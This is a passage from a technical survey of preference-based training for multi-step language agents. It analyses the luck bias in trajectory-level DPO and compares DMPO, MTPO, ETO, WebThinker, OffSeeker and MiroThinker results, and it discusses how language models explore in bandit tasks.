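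$$R(\tau)=\underbrace{\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}}_{\text{what DPO uses}}+\underbrace{V_1(u)}_{\text{same for both attempts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\Big(V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The middle term depends only on the task, so it cancels when DPO compares two attempts. The luck term compares the page that came back with the average page that could have come back after that action. It does not cancel, because one attempt may have been luckier. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) similarly splits a trajectory's return into an average, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of the environment's. Trajectory-level DPO omits the luck term, so it attributes a lucky success to the agent's choices.

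If the history and the action fully determine the next page, the luck term is zero. Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) uses the same trajectory-level loss as above. Their contribution is the proof that it leads to the best policy under this condition. A Python interpreter usually meets the condition because the code determines the output. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds an exploration bonus to trajectory-level DPO and likewise limits its guarantees to deterministic environments.

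For random environments, Xiong and colleagues show that, with at least 90% probability, the bias is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual luck terms. They suggest training another network to estimate $V_t$ and correcting each comparison for luck, but did not try it. Adding a network would lose much of DPO's simplicity, which is part of its appeal, and they note that it would make the distinction between DPO and reinforcement learning less clear.

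### A safe action and a risky one

An example with invented numbers shows how much luck can matter. A shopping agent has time for one more purchase. It can buy an item that meets most of the requirements and always scores 0.7, or try to buy a flash-sale item that meets all of them. The flash-sale item is sold out half the time, and the agent scores 1 if it gets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

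| | Safe item | Risky item |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy under the KL penalty | 88% | 12% |
| Single-answer formula applied to trajectories | 9% | 91% |
| DPO trained on pairs ranked by outcome | 50% | 50% |

The safe item scores 0.7 on average and the risky one 0.5. The reference policy picks each equally often, so the best policy favours the safe item by $e^{(0.7-0.5)/0.1}=e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, and picks it 88% of the time. The formula with the luck term splits each individual score into parts. When the risky item is in stock, its score of 1 is the sum of −0.14 for the choice, 0.64 for the task and 0.50 for luck. When it has sold out, the first two numbers are the same but luck is −0.50, so the score is 0.

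**The 91%.** There are three possible trajectories. The single-answer formula weights each by its probability under the reference policy times $e^{R/\beta}$:

- safe purchase: $0.5\times e^{7}\approx 548$
- risky purchase, in stock: $0.25\times e^{10}\approx 5{,}507$
- risky purchase, sold out: $0.25\times e^{0}=0.25$

The risky trajectories have 91% of the total weight, almost all of it on the one where the item is in stock. No policy can produce this distribution, because half of all risky purchases fail whatever the agent does. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that weighting trajectories by their exponentiated reward replaces the average over outcomes with a soft maximum, which the best outcome dominates even if bad outcomes are likely. In this example, the risky purchase gets a value of 0.93 instead of 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement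 Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the remedy, which is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimise only the agent's, and this restores the 88%.

DPO fits the policy to pairs of attempts instead of computing these weights, and the developer here always prefers the attempt with the higher score. When a pair contains one safe and one risky purchase, the risky one wins if the item was in stock and loses if it had sold out, so each wins half the time. Pairs of two risky purchases give no signal about which option to choose, because the agent made the same choice in both. The loss is smallest when the two options have equal implicit rewards, which leaves the policy at 50%. The safe purchase's score of 0.7 has no effect, since any score between 0 and 1 would produce the same rankings.

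Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to prove that even infinitely many rankings of this kind may not reveal the best action. Their safe action scores 0, and their risky one has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning some positive amount. The risky action is better on average if that amount is 11 but not if it is 9, yet the rankings are the same in both cases.

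Training on such rankings can make the policy worse. If the flash-sale item is in stock 60% of the time, its average score is 0.6, still below the safe item's 0.7, and the best policy chooses the safe item 73% of the time. But the flash-sale item now wins 60% of the mixed pairs. DPO turns those odds of 1.5 to 1 into $1.5^{1/\beta}=1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and chooses the flash-sale item 98% of the time.

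Noisier labels would help. In the earlier example of an item that is in stock half the time, suppose the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores as rewards. It prefers a successful risky purchase to the safe one only 57% of the time, because the scores differ by just 0.3, but prefers the safe purchase to a failed risky one 67% of the time. The safe item then wins 55% of mixed pairs, and DPO chooses it about 87% of the time, close to the correct 88%. The labeller disagrees with the scores more often when they are close together, so its labels reflect the size of the gap. An automatic check that always prefers the higher score loses this information.

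Knox and colleagues propose a different model of human preferences, in which people compare decisions by their regret, meaning how much worse they were on average than the best available decision. The safe purchase has a regret of 0 and the risky one 0.2, whether or not the item was in stock. In a simple delivery game, this model predicted people's preferences better than one based on total reward. Knox and colleagues also prove that rankings by regret identify the best policies, even without noise. Regret is hard to measure for a browsing agent, because a check on one final answer doesn't show what an action would have achieved on average.

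Other methods that learn from outcomes have the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) tests models that learn which actions went with high scores and then act as if aiming for a high score. Its gambling task offers one action with a sure reward and two risky ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, such a model chooses the gambles over the better safe action even with unlimited data.

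### How predictable are search results and web pages?

A search tool is nearly deterministic if it uses a frozen collection of documents and a fixed ranking method, because the same query always returns the same results. A self-hosted website is also nearly deterministic if the developer resets it before each attempt. The live web is less predictable because search rankings change, items sell out, and pages sometimes fail to load. Conversations are even less predictable, and Xiong and colleagues name replies from a person or another language model as a case where their loss is biased.

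A different advertisement on the page adds no luck if the agent's chances of success stay the same. But suppose a query brings up the key page half the time, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time with that page and 10% without it. The result of that one search then raises or lowers the agent's expected score by about 0.4, when the maximum score is 1.

Getting the same page on every attempt is also not enough. In the shampoo task, a customer's orders are the same each time the agent looks, but the agent can't tell from the home page which order contains shampoo. Other customers' accounts look the same at the start, so the policy must treat them alike, and the result is random given what it has seen. The flash sale works the same way if half of all shops always have the item and the other half never do. Each shop gives the same result every time, but the pairs still split evenly and DPO still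 ends up at 50%.

A Python interpreter is different because the agent has already written the code that determines the output. Browsing is most like this when the agent can predict what a click will bring up, and least like it when the agent is searching for something it doesn't know. The bias is therefore hardest to rule out while the agent is gathering information.

### DMPO

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) were concerned that the normalisers would not cancel, because each situation has its own and two attempts pass through different situations. Their method, DMPO, changes the objective so that there is only one normaliser. The derivation by Xiong and colleagues shows that, without this change, the normalisers still cancel from one step to the next if the environment is deterministic.

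It does this by changing what the KL penalty compares. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(h,a)$ is the share of its time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in situation $h$ taking action $a$. Each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one. DMPO penalises the agent for drifting from the reference policy's occupancy measure, and the best solution then has the familiar form:

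$$d^*(h,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}(h,a)\,e^{r(h,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $r(h,a)$ is the reward for a single step, and $Z$ is the same in every situation. Summing the rewards along an attempt adds a $\beta\log Z$ term for each step. A nine-step attempt would therefore contribute more than a four-step one, and the terms would not cancel when the two are compared. DMPO divides each attempt's discounted total by the sum of its discount weights. This length normalisation leaves exactly one $\beta\log Z$ on each side of the comparison, so the terms cancel.

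How often an agent reaches a late step depends on all the actions that led there. The first action therefore affects the occupancy of every step, and the last action affects only one. The page probabilities cancel as before, and collecting the remaining terms gives the trajectory-level DPO loss with a weight on each action:

$$\phi(t,n)=\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1-\gamma^{\,n-t+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^{\,n}}.$$

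The weight is 1 for the first action and falls with each later one. Only the first action counts as $\gamma$ approaches 0, and the weights fall in equal steps as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the nine-action shampoo attempt with $\gamma=0.9$, the weight is 1 for opening the account page, 0.24 for turning to the second page of orders (the seventh action), and 0.07 for the final answer.

Shi and colleagues argue that weighting early actions more heavily reduces the influence of noise late in rejected attempts, where their agents often repeated actions or wrote meaningless words. Consistent with this, a smaller $\gamma$ worked best with noisy rejected attempts and a larger one with cleaner data. DMPO also did better than trajectory-level DPO in most of their tests. But the weights depend only on an action's position, not on whether it mattered. In the shampoo attempt, the action that made the difference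 gets about a quarter of the weight of a routine first click.

They also acknowledge that DMPO is an approximation. A situation includes everything that has happened so far, so an agent can only reach it through the earlier situations, in the proportions that the site allows. The ideal occupancy measure may break these constraints, and then no policy can achieve it. In changing multi-step environments, they write, "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective", though they consider DMPO a good approximation and say it is exact in many cases. DMPO doesn't help with the flash sale, because for attempts with a single action the weight is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's, so the policy stays at 50%.

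### MTPO

Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), by Lang and colleagues, allows for a random environment from the start. It was designed for conversations, where the other speaker's replies are unpredictable. A labeller compares two whole conversations that began from the same prompt, rather than individual replies, because a reply's quality may depend on what comes later. For example, asking the user a question can look worse than answering immediately but lead to a better answer.

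MTPO also drops the assumption that a hidden score explains people's preferences. People might prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no score can represent. Its aim is instead a policy that does well against every alternative:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a conversation produced by $\pi$ to one produced by $\pi'$, averaged over everything the environment might do. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

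To find it, MTPO has the policy compete against itself. The value $Q(h,a)$ of a reply is the chance that the conversation ends up preferred to a fresh one by the same policy, minus a KL penalty. The fresh conversation starts from the beginning instead of from $h$, so a reply must lead to a result that is good overall and not merely good for a conversation that has already gone badly. Each round then updates the policy as follows:

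$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q(h,a)}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update and $\alpha$ the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. Lang and colleagues prove that these updates, when calculated exactly, converge to the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalised objective. In practice, they train one network to predict preferences and another to estimate values, and they leave out the part of the update that keeps each new policy close to the last one. MTPO is thus a reinforcement learning method and needs new conversations throughout training, whereas DPO can learn from a fixed set of pairs.

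$Q$ averages over the environment's responses, so a single lucky response does not distort it. But it measures how often the policy wins, not by how much. In the flash-sale example, the safe and risky purchases each beat the other half the time, so MTPO also stays at 50% if the labels only rank the outcomes. This is the correct solution for MTPO's objective, which differs from maximising the average score.

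The 2024 experiments used models with up to 3 billion parameters. In one, a model acting as a teacher explained a topic to a simulated student, and a judge model compared the lessons. With the 770-million-parameter model, the judge preferred lessons from the best version of MTPO 72% of the time over those from a model trained on ratings of individual replies. It preferred them 71% of the time over those from a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on whole conversations.

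In another experiment, the model acted as a car dealer trying to get a high price. MTPO learned from comparisons and achieved an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved from the prices themselves. However, the comparisons were more informative than plain rankings, because Lang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each preference from the two prices, so a larger difference in price produced a stronger preference.

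## How much do agents gain from preferences between whole trajectories?

Training on preferences between whole trajectories usually adds a few points to the score of an agent that can already do the task. It helps much less when the agent cannot yet do the task. In the earliest experiments, a stronger teacher supplied most of the preferred trajectories, so those gains are weak evidence that the agent learned to explore. More recent systems follow preference training with reinforcement learning, and the most detailed reports do not separate the gains from each stage.

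### ETO's training loop

Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), a 2024 method from Song and colleagues, begins with imitation. For WebShop, they gathered demonstrations of 1,938 shopping tasks from people and GPT-4, keeping GPT-4's attempts only if they scored above 0.7. The demonstrations averaged about five turns. Supervised training on them turned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, into a basic shopping agent.

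This agent then attempted each training task once. Song and colleagues compared each attempt with the demonstration for the same task, ranked the two by final reward, and dropped ties. They trained the agent on the remaining pairs with trajectory-level DPO, using $\beta=0.1$. The next round repeated this process with the improved agent and the same tasks and demonstrations. Each round, they also reset the reference policy to the current agent, so DPO penalised divergence from that agent rather than from an earlier one. They ran two rounds on WebShop.

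The alternatives in the table all start from the same imitation agent. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is supervised training on the agent's own successful attempts, which Song and colleagues combined with the demonstrations. Best-of-10 keeps the attempt with the highest true reward out of ten. The last two columns give average rewards in two text simulations, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores). Both use test tasks that differ from the training tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water.

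| Method | WebShop reward | WebShop success rate | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 33.0% | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Best-of-10 | 63.8 | 35.0% | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 34.5% | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 33.5% | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 37.5% | 65.0 | 72.4 |

ETO came first everywhere. On WebShop it beat imitation by 4.3 points of reward and made nine more perfect purchases in 200 test tasks. A difference of nine tasks could easily be chance, but the improvement recurred with other models, from 66.3 to 70.7 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 60.1 to 66.2 for Mistral-7B. The comparison with RFT is the most informative because both methods use the same demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. RFT, which learns only from the successful attempts, gained half a point.

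PPO did badly outside WebShop. Song and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability, which they say was worse in ALFWorld because the reward there is either 0 or 1. WebGPT's results depended heavily on tuning, so a poor PPO run from 2024 is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

*Beyond Policy Optimization* (2025) uses ETO as a baseline on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and reports a lower WebShop score of 59.6, up from 54.3 for the untuned model. That increase comes from the whole method, including imitation. The same procedure had raised the much weaker Llama-2 from 17.9 to 67.4, so the demonstrations and the set-up evidently matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

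### Where the gains stopped

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the agents improved for two rounds of training, and their performance began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent was worse than the imitation agent it had started from.

Song and colleagues blame overfitting. The demonstrations never change and the agent keeps attempting the same tasks, which limits the number of useful contrasts. The rule about ties limits it further, because a task drops out of the data once the agent matches the demonstration's score. Resetting the reference policy may also contribute, since small drifts from three successive reference policies can add up to a large one.

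The demonstrations were essential. In one experiment, Song and colleagues skipped imitation and had the untuned Llama-2 attempt WebShop tasks with more random word choices. They then trained it on pairs of its own attempts, ranked by reward.

| Training without demonstrations | WebShop reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| DPO on the agent's own pairs | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then DPO | 51.2 |

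DPO alone made the agent worse. Training it to copy its own successful trajectories gained 30.5 points, and applying DPO afterwards added another 2.8. The best of these agents still scored 12 points below one trained by plain imitation.

Song and colleagues do not test why DPO failed here, but the loss suggests two reasons. The first is that the preferred attempt in a pair may still be poor. An untuned agent that makes a perfect purchase 7.5% of the time will produce many pairs in which a reward of 0.2 beats a reward of 0. DPO favours the attempt that scored 0.2, whereas RFT discards both attempts. The data have poor coverage, meaning that they contain little of the behaviour the agent needs to learn.

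The second reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two attempts' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred attempt by 1 and that of the rejected attempt by 5. The gap has grown by 4, so the loss is the same as if the preferred attempt had risen by 4 and the rejected one had stayed the same. But the preferred attempt is now only 37% as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to attempts outside the pair, possibly including ones with commands the website can't read. This can do more damage to an agent that has already learned the format from demonstrations. For this reason, *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), a later method that compares single actions, uses a supervised loss alongside the preference loss.

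Song and colleagues also compared individual actions instead of whole attempts. They replayed the first few steps of a demonstration, let the agent choose the next action and finish the task, and used the final reward to decide whether its action or the expert's was better. With the same settings as ETO, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times smaller and a stronger KL penalty raised it to 62.8, just below imitation, and training on both action and attempt pairs gave 64.3. The final reward probably mislabelled some actions. If the agent picks a good product and then forgets to select the colour, the low reward counts against the choice of product. Later step-level methods grade individual actions more carefully, so this result doesn't rule out comparing actions.

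Trajectory-level pairs have a similar problem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, even if the mistake came halfway through. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) places ETO at the coarsest end of preference learning for much the same reason.

### When the expert usually wins

ETO's agent explores during data collection, but it contributes mostly failures to the preference pairs. The GPT-4 demonstrations for WebShop all scored above 0.7, while the imitation agent averaged 0.63, so the demonstration must have been preferred in most pairs. Song and colleagues do not report how often the agent's trajectory was preferred.

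This limits what the results can show about exploration. Good behaviour that is new to the agent can appear in a preferred trajectory only when the agent's own attempt beats the expert's, for example by scoring 1 where GPT-4 scored 0.75. The agent makes one attempt per task per round, so if it opens a second page of results 2% of the time, it has about a 4% chance of doing so on a given task over two rounds. If no demonstrator opened the second page either, an agent trained with ETO will almost never learn that it was worth opening. Putta and colleagues' Agent Q instead uses tree search to look for better actions than the agent's usual choice.

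The agent may also learn to sound like the expert. GPT-4 and Llama-2 phrase their reasoning differently, and the agent can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected trajectories, even one unrelated to shopping. The RFT comparison doesn't rule this out, because RFT never trains the agent to move away from its own phrasing.

In an example from Song and colleagues, the ETO agent earned a higher reward than the imitation agent without searching any differently. The task was to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under 40 dollars. Both agents typed the same query and opened the same product. The imitation agent bought it without selecting the "3pc" option and scored 0.5. The ETO agent, which had learned to finish the purchase properly, selected the option first and scored 1.

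ETO's ScienceWorld example is more encouraging. When asked to find an animal, the imitation agent looked around the living room twice and settled on a finger painting, while the ETO agent went outside and found a frog egg. This is exploration within a task, and it may partly explain why ETO did so well on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. But this is a single hand-picked case, and the agent could have learned to change rooms from the ScienceWorld demonstrations, which came from a search program that already had the information needed to complete each task.

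### The quality of the losing side

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO, a variant of DPO that gives early actions more weight, always with expert trajectories as the preferred side. Their experiments are therefore no better as evidence of exploration, but they show how much the rejected side matters. In a noisy setting, Shi and colleagues used their agents' repetitive or meaningless attempts as the rejected side, and in a clean setting they removed these and used the rest. The table gives average rewards for Llama-2-7B, multiplied by 100.

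| | Imitation | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, noisy | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| WebShop, clean | 63.1 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| ScienceWorld, seen tasks, noisy | 56.8 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| ScienceWorld, seen tasks, clean | 56.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks, noisy | 56.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks, clean | 56.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

On WebShop, cleaner data improved DMPO by 3.5 points, while replacing DPO with DMPO on clean data added only 0.3. The DPO figures for clean data come from ETO, which also collects fresh attempts between rounds, so the gap between DPO's noisy and clean results may not be due to cleaning alone. Still, a developer with limited time would do better to fix the data first. In the clean WebShop result, a second team also confirmed ETO's gain and found it to be larger, at 6.7 points.

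Rejecting broken attempts teaches the agent to stop producing incoherent output, which it can learn in one easy step. A rejected attempt that searches sensibly but buys the wrong shoe is more useful, because it differs from the preferred attempt in its shopping decisions.

With noisy data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two models. It lost on ALFWorld's familiar tasks with both models, by four points with Llama-2. Several of its wins were tiny. With Mistral-7B on WebShop, it won by 0.6 points, which is about how much scores varied between training runs with different random seeds.

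DMPO's advantage over DPO is clearest when the rejected attempts are long. Shi and colleagues sorted noisy rejected attempts in ScienceWorld into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. DPO performed worse as the rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's performance stayed steady.

The way the two losses sum over actions makes this plausible. In plain DPO, every action in a rejected attempt has a weight of 1, so a 40-step attempt has four times the total weight of a 10-step one. An agent stuck in a loop can fill most of those 40 steps with the same useless click. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, DMPO's weights add up to 9.4 for the 40-step attempt and 4.6 for the 10-step one, so the longer attempt has only about twice the weight. Browsing agents that make hundreds of tool calls should have this problem more than a shopping agent that needs five turns,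 but Shi and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models in simulated environments.

### Pairs from the agent's own attempts

Having the agent produce both sides of every pair gives a fairer test of what preferences add. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WebThinker* for a research agent that searches the live web, follows links and writes reports. They built it on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that could already use the tools when prompted, so they skipped imitation. Skipping it had failed with untuned Llama-2 but worked here, probably because QwQ-32B already solved a fair share of the tasks.

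The agent made several attempts at each task, and Li and colleagues compared them in pairs. They preferred a correct attempt to an incorrect one. If both were correct, they preferred the one with fewer tool calls. If the number of tool calls was also equal, they preferred the shorter one, provided that the difference in length was large enough. For reports, which have no correct answer, they compared quality instead of correctness. After a round of DPO, they built new pairs from the updated agent's attempts and ran a second round with that agent as the reference policy.

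| Share of questions answered correctly | No training | Offline DPO | Two rounds of online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 68.7% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 44.7% | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| WebWalkerQA (finding facts on websites) | 41.9% | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.0% | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 42.1% | 43.2% | 45.4% |

Preference training added 3.3 points on average. About two thirds of that gain required the online version, probably because its second round uses fresh attempts and can correct mistakes that the first round left or introduced. The largest gain was on WebWalkerQA, which depends most on navigating websites. That gain is also the most reliable, because the benchmark has 680 test questions. The gain on GAIA amounts to four questions out of 103. The quality of written reports rose only from 8.0 to 8.1 out of 10.

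The tools mattered more than the training. Without the module that lets the agent search and read pages in depth, the average fell to 38.3%. Removing only the ability to click links lowered the average by 2.8 points, nearly as much as preference training had added.

WebThinker's second rule could discourage exploration within a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right by answering from the first page it reads, and those 70 plus another 20 right by checking a second page. Comparing a quick attempt with a careful one on each task gives 70 pairs in which both are right, and the quick one is preferred because it uses fewer tools. In another 20 pairs, only the careful attempt is right, so it is preferred. The remaining 10 tasks give no pair. The quick attempt is therefore preferred in 78% of pairs, even though correctness takes priority in each one. Unless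 the agent can tell when a first page is doubtful, DPO will push it towards the quick approach, which is less accurate. WebThinker's accuracy did rise, but Li and colleagues did not test the rule separately, so its effect on how much the agent reads is unknown.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how much the preference stage improves a research agent. The team first trained Qwen3-8B on 33,000 demonstrations from stronger models. This agent then made several attempts at each task, and a judge model scored each attempt for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. One round of DPO on this fixed set improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points and 2.2 on average. On BrowseComp, its score rose from 10.6%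 to 12.8%.

Models with 4 and 14 billion parameters also improved, although the smaller one gained only 0.4 points on BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart. The gains are small but appear in every comparison. Both trajectories in each pair came from the trained agent, so the gains cannot have come from copying a teacher's phrasing again. The agent could still have learned what the judge favors, because the judge scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

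Zhou and colleagues present offline training on trajectory pairs as a cheap substitute for online reinforcement learning. In their trial, 50 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the search fees for offline training at zero, but this excludes collecting the attempts used in the pairs, which also required a search tool. Offline training saves money because those attempts can be collected once and reused.

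### The two MiroThinker reports

MiroThinker is a family of open research agents from the company MiroMind. The company's paper, *MiroThinker* (2025), describes version 1.0, which has up to 72 billion parameters and can make up to 600 tool calls per task. To fit that many into its context, the agent keeps all its reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool results. Training has three stages: imitation, preference learning and reinforcement learning.

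Several strong open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, produced research trajectories for the agent to imitate. MiroMind's developers removed repetitions and invalid tool calls, then trained the agent on the rest, using the tool results only as context.

The preference stage uses pairs of complete trajectories synthesised from the imitation-trained model, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect one. The developers decided against rules about planning length or number of steps because they found that such rules introduce bias and don't carry over well between domains. WebThinker takes the opposite approach. In the example with the second page, pairing by correctness alone would remove all 70 pairs won by the quick attempt, and the careful attempt would win the remaining 20.

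They also filter both sides. A preferred trajectory must have coherent reasoning, an explicit plan and a clear, correct answer. A rejected one must still reach a valid final answer, and neither may be repetitive, cut off or malformed. This fits the DMPO results, where broken attempts made poor rejected examples. But requiring an explicit plan is a rule about structure, so the agent learns mostly, but not only, about correctness from the pairs. Discarding attempts that never reached an answer also means the agent doesn't learn directly from searches that ran out of steps, which may be a common way for a research agent to fail.

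The loss adds a supervised term for the preferred trajectory:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{traj}}-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n^+}\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid h_t^+).$$

The second, supervised term grows whenever the preferred trajectory becomes less likely. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the preferred trajectory fell by 1 and that of the rejected one by 5, so the DPO loss decreased. The supervised term adds $\lambda$ to the total loss for the preferred trajectory's drop of 1.

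The last stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=R(\tau_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(\tau_j).$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. GRPO doesn't need PPO's second network because it uses the group's average reward in place of that network's predictions. MiroThinker's reward combines a judge model's verdict on the answer with a penalty for ignoring format instructions. Each batch of attempts is used for one update, and the updated agent then makes a new batch.

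The developers also filter out successes that involved long runs of network errors or pointless retries, and failures caused by a missing answer format or endless repetition. Because attempts take very different amounts of time, the system collects finished attempts until it has a full batch and returns unfinished tasks to the queue. The longest searches are therefore the most likely to be left out of a given update.

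After reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter agent used its tools far more than it did after imitation, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average. The report credits reinforcement learning for this, but the preference stage, DPO, came between imitation and reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may be due to DPO. The report also acknowledges that some of the extra tool calls were redundant or contributed little.

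*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (March 2026) adds a "mid-training" stage before imitation to teach single steps, such as writing a plan with a first search, deciding what to do next, or summarising partial results. The pairing rule, filters and added supervised loss are the same as before. For the smaller model, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, the developers also use preference distillation, in which a stronger model supplies guidance beyond the labels on the pairs. They report that it works better than standard DPO but give no figures.

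Two changes to the reinforcement learning stage concern training exploration. Long-running attempts now get priority, so that difficult tasks don't drop out of the training data for long. The other change protects unlikely choices. When an attempt does worse than its group's average, GRPO pushes down everything the agent wrote in it, and words that were already unlikely can become practically impossible. The developers therefore make the KL penalty stronger for these words:

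$$\beta_t=\beta_0+\beta_{\mathrm{ent}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\hat A<0\ \text{ and }\ \log\pi_\theta(w_t\mid\cdot)<c\big].$$

Here $w_t$ is a word fragment, $c$ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A rare search phrase that fails once can then still appear again in a task where it would help. This is meant to prevent the loss of entropy that WebGPT's developers worried about.

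MiroThinker-1.7-mini scored 16.7% better on average across five benchmarks than version 1.5 of the same size, while using 43% fewer interaction rounds. Version 1.0 had improved while interacting more, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how well an agent explores. The developers attribute version 1.7's improvement mainly to mid-training, which makes each step more useful. But they compare finished systems, and neither report includes a version without the preference stage, so it is unknown how much DPO contributed to either system. The nearest available estimate is OffSeeker's 2.2 points.

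The 1.7 report does isolate one large gain, which comes from checks added after training. MiroThinker-H1 is MiroThinker-1.7 with checks while it works and before it answers, and these raise its BrowseComp score from 74.0% to 88.2%. On 295 questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often failed, the step-level checks alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211.

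## Do trajectory preferences teach an agent to explore?

In 2024, most language models explored badly even in games that mainly test exploration. Training on preferences between whole trajectories has since taught one model to gather information better across ten kinds of game, and some of that skill carried over to games it had not trained on. On a shopping site, similar training raised an agent's success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, but the agent still almost never looked past the first page of results.

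### Language models and slot machines

The simplest test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit. The player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability, and sees a result only for the button it presses. It has to use some presses to find the best button and should use the rest to collect rewards from it. A language model chooses each press by reading the record of its earlier ones, with no training between presses, so the game measures in-task exploration.

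Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a plain prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never returned to it. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's rewards so far. It failed without the summary. A browsing agent gets no such summary and has to work out from a long record of clicks and pages which searches have been productive.

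Later models do better. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that reasoning models beat other models of the same size from the same provider, although models still got worse at using what they had seen as tasks grew from small to moderate. By August 2026, some mid-sized models could match UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, as long as the buttons had meaningless names. UCB1 scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button, then presses the button with the highest score.

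In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested what happens when the buttons' names do mean something. They used three buttons and measured regret, the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best one, on a scale from 0 (always pressing the best button) to 1 (always pressing the worst).

| Regret | Random strings as names | "Highest" on the best button | "Highest" on the worst button |
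|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The payouts in these runs had no random variation, so pressing each button once would have shown that the label was false. Two of the three models still mostly kept pressing the button called "Highest". Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when the researchers made every payout negative by subtracting 100, although this didn't change which button was best.

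Search results also have persuasive labels, in their titles and order. An agent that trusts the order saves time if the search engine has ranked the pages well, but otherwise the agent may behave like the models that trusted "Highest".

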